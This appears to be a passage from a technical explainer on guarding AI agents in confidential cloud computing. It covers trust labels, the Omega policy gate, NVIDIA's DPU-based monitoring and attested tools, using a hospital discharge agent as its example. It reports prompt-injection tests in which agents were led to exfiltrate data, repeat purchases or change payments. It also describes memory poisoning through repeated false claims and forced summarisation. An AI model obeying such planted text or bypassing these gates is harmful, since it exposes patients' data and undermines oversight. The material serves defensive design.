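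FIDES, from Microsoft researchers, uses similar labels but lets the model revise its plan as it works. It can keep untrusted text in a variable that the planning model refers to by name without seeing the contents. When the agent combines several inputs, the labels follow two rules, which in simplified form are:

trust(result) = lowest trust of any input

secrecy(result) = highest secrecy of any input

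A letter based on a confidential record and an unverified email is therefore both confidential and unverified. A long-term memory store must keep these labels with each record. Otherwise, the agent could save an address as unverified and later retrieve it without that label.

### A gate inside the protected VM

CaMeL and FIDES don't by themselves protect the labels and policy checks from the host operator. Omega, the system described in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, runs the gate in the same confidential VM as the agents but at a higher privilege level. Its design uses three of the levels that AMD SEV-SNP provides:

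- A small monitor at the highest level sets up the others and measures the software as it starts.
- The platform software and the policy gate run at the middle level. They control storage, network access and the connection to a GPU in confidential mode.
- The agents and the language model run at the lowest level, each in its own sandbox. They can't access the gate's memory or the network directly.

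When an agent calls an outside tool or another agent, the gate parses the message and checks it against a policy. The agent's supplier writes a policy template, and the user fills in details such as permitted addresses. Omega translates the policy for Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source policy engine. A rule for the discharge agent could allow `send_email` only if the recipient is on a list and the agent hasn't already sent an email during this task. If a request fails the check, the agent receives an error and can try something else.

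Omega also keeps a log of agents' actions and policy decisions. It encrypts each entry and numbers it with a trusted counter, so the host operator can't secretly alter the log or restore an old version. The agents' long-term memory uses the same storage.

That memory has its own commands, `save_state` and `get_state`. Omega's policy language covers calls to tools and other agents, but the published design doesn't describe rules for these two commands. A hospital that wants the gate to check every allergy and recipient could put its records behind a tool instead, so that each read or write becomes a tool call.

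Omega attests the platform once and agrees on an encryption key with the user, so it doesn't have to repeat a full attestation for every request. For each request, it measures only the input, the user's policy and the result, and combines these measurements with saved ones of the agent and model. The developers proved mathematically that a valid report can come only from a genuine Omega system. The proof assumes that the hardware's own attestation is sound, so it doesn't cover a quote forged with a stolen Intel or AMD key.

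### How well Omega's gate worked

The developers tested the gate with five kinds of attack, using GPT-OSS-120B, simulated tools and 20 user prompts for each kind. They repeated the tests ten times.

| Attack | Rule that blocks it | Success without the gate | Success with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending private data out | Only listed servers and addresses | 99.5% | 0% |
| Repeating an action, such as a purchase | One call at most | 90% | 0% |
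| Opening forbidden files | Only listed files | 100% | 0% |
| Using privileged tools | No tool without explicit permission | 99.5% | 0% |
| Changing the plan, such as the amount of a payment | User must confirm | 100% | 0%, if the user refuses |

The zeros show that the gate enforces its rules. But the developers wrote each policy for an attack they already knew, so they didn't test whether a hospital could write the right rules before an attack. The last result also depends on an attentive user.

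Without an attack, GPT-OSS-120B made the correct tool call in 99% of tasks. A malicious prompt reduced this to 71%, and turning on the gate raised it to 81%. Two smaller models followed the same pattern, but one improved only from 18% to 27%. The gate therefore stops the harmful action but doesn't always get the agent back to its task. The developers didn't report how often the policies block legitimate work when there is no attack.

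Each policy check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for a call to the model. The first attestation took longer, at 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent, but Omega can reuse most of the result, so later requests add about 0.2 seconds.

Omega's other gains come from running many agents in one VM. It started agents 181 times as fast as a setup that gives each agent its own confidential VM, used about a tenth of the memory, and passed messages between agents in a third to a seventh of the time. In a simulation with 64 servers and 10,000 agents, the longest scheduling delays were about a twentieth as long.

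The tested prototype lacked the privilege levels and the measured startup, so the attack tests show that the policy engine works, but not that the hardware keeps a compromised agent away from it. The developers estimate that switching between privilege levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time. MemTrust also puts its access rules inside the TEE and includes them in the measurement, but its published evaluation doesn't test them against attacks like these.

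### A gate on a separate processor

A gate can also run on a different chip from the agent. NVIDIA's OpenShell Reference Architecture uses three kinds of processor, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries*. Rubin GPUs run the model, and Vera processors run the agent and its tools inside a restricted environment called OpenShell. BlueField-4 data processing units (DPUs) run monitoring software called Sentry and enforce the security policies.

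NVIDIA claims that Sentry can isolate and stop an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its software boundary, and that moving this work to BlueField-4 increases agent capacity by up to 20%. It also claims that a connection to ServiceNow's software lets a business revoke an agent's access within seconds. Help Net Security reports no independent tests of these claims. The banks BBVA and Santander are exploring the architecture.

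Because the gate runs on a separate chip, the data processing unit (DPU), it can keep working even if a malicious PDF gives an attacker control of the agent's operating system. But a DPU normally belongs to whoever runs the server, so a hospital that distrusts the host operator needs evidence of what software the DPU is running. A compromised DPU can do serious damage. For example, Eclypsium's attack on model weights could start from one.

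A DPU also has no access to a confidential VM's private memory. It can block a connection to an unknown server, but it can't check whether an encrypted email contains the right patient's letter unless the VM gives it the contents or the key.

### Checks at the tool

All these gates fail if the agent can bypass them. If the hospital's mail server accepts any request with the right password, and the agent has that password, a compromised agent can send letters directly. The gate should therefore hold the password and never give it to the agent.

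Attested tool protocols also let the agent and the tool check each other. The mail server can require proof that a request came through an approved gate, and the gate can require proof of what code the tool runs. The second check prevents someone from replacing a tool or secretly changing its description, which agents read when choosing tools. AttestMCP and BlockA2A cover parts of this, and Omega's design includes attestation of tools. But a genuine tool can still return false information, so the gate should label its results as it would those from any other outside source.

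| Design | Where the decision is made | What it stops well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoped credentials and namespaces | Database | Access to other patients' records | False content in the patient's own records |
| CaMeL and FIDES | Software that runs or supervises the plan | Untrusted text that tries to add actions or recipients | False statements in a permitted letter; tampering by the host operator |
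| Omega and MemTrust | Privileged software inside the TEE | Forbidden requests, even on an untrusted host | Harm that the rules allow |
| OpenShell | Agent's sandbox and a separate DPU | Attempts to leave the sandbox, according to NVIDIA | Content hidden inside a confidential VM |
| Attested tool protocols | Gate and tool | Imitation tools and calls that bypass the gate | False results from a genuine tool |

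### Permitted requests and wrong labels

A gate can't stop a harmful action that its rules permit. Suppose a forged referral letter causes the model to recommend amoxicillin to Jane Miller, who is allergic to penicillin. The doctor is allowed to read her records, and the family doctor is allowed to receive the letter, so the gate allows both requests. The earlier check of recommended drugs against the allergy list would catch this error but not a wrong dose, and no hospital can write a rule for every medical mistake.

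Asking staff to approve more actions helps only while they read the requests. If a ward discharges 40 patients a day and the agent asks for three approvals per patient, staff will get 120 requests and will soon approve most of them without reading them. The hospital should require confirmation only for rare changes with serious consequences, such as a new recipient.

Labels can be wrong too. If a receptionist scans a forged letter, the software may label it as coming from hospital staff because a staff account uploaded it. The scanner should therefore record both who uploaded the document and who is named as its author. Torres and colleagues also consider attackers who work for the organisation or one of its suppliers, whose messages may automatically get a trusted label.

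### Summaries that lose their sources

Agents regularly compress old conversations into summaries, which can erase the labels. Suppose a summary combines a doctor's note, a nurse's message and the false pharmacy email into "Pharmacy: new address confirmed." Because the agent wrote the summary, a poorly designed system labels it as the agent's own work. The model may also have added the word "confirmed."

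Dash and colleagues tested attacks that exploit this step. The attacker repeats a false claim in several places, and the model treats repetition as a sign of importance. The claim entered memory in 45% of cases on OpenClaw and 85% on Hermes, which compresses its memory at only 2,200 characters. An attacker can also send a long document to trigger the compression at a convenient moment.

FIDES's rule avoids this by giving the summary the lowest trust of any input, but the agent then trusts less and less of its memory. If 5% of records are unverified and each summary combines 20 records at random, the share of unverified summaries is

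1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The gate would hold most of the agent's work for review. The hospital can avoid this by summarising clinicians' notes and outside messages separately. It should also keep allergies and recipients as individual records and never take them from a summary.

### Policies that change the measurement

The hospital has to protect the policy from the host operator, who could otherwise add a rule that allows any recipient. One way is to include the policy in the VM's measurement. Every policy change then changes the measurement and requires a new reference value, as a kernel update does. If the policy contained the recipient list, even adding a pharmacy would require a new reference value.

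A better design separates the parts by how often they change. The measured image contains the gate and a public key. The policy is a separate file. Two authorised people sign it, and the gate checks it with that key. The recipient list is an ordinary record that staff can change under the policy's rules.

This arrangement has its own rollback problem, because the operator could supply an old policy whose signatures are still valid. The gate therefore needs a policy version number that it can compare with an outside counter, as it does for the memory. Omega instead includes the policy's hash in the report for each request. The platform's measurement stays the same, but the user has to check that the hash is correct.

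### Who may watch a hidden agent

A confidential VM hides patient records from the cloud company, but it also hides what the agent does inside the VM. If an attacker gets the discharge agent to run code that attacks other servers, the company can see the network traffic but not the instructions, memory or tool calls behind it. The usual solution is to install monitoring software with broad access, which lets whoever controls it read the patient records.

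The hospital can reduce this conflict by giving each party only the information it needs. The gate receives every request in plaintext inside the VM, so it can check the content and send out a limited record. The cloud company might receive only the number of refused requests and an alert when the agent tries to reach a forbidden server. The hospital's security team could see which rule the agent broke and which type of record it requested. An auditor could open the full log with a key that requires approval from two people.

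Omega supports part of this. It returns the relevant log entries with each result, and its attestation lets users and regulators verify that the log came from a genuine system. Shiina and colleagues showed in tests of disclosure logs that detailed logging doesn't have to be slow.

Even without a name, a log entry that shows a request for HIV medication at 3 p.m. may identify a patient. The cloud company can also tell from frequent alerts when the hospital is busy, so the gate should send routine counts on a fixed schedule and reserve immediate alerts for serious violations.

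The gate may also miss an attack, or the attacker may take it over. Stopping an agent requires much less access than reading its memory, and the host operator can always shut down the VM. The hospital can agree in advance on what outside evidence justifies a shutdown, such as traffic to a forbidden network, and keep its manual discharge procedure ready. After a shutdown, the key broker can withhold the memory key until someone has examined the log.
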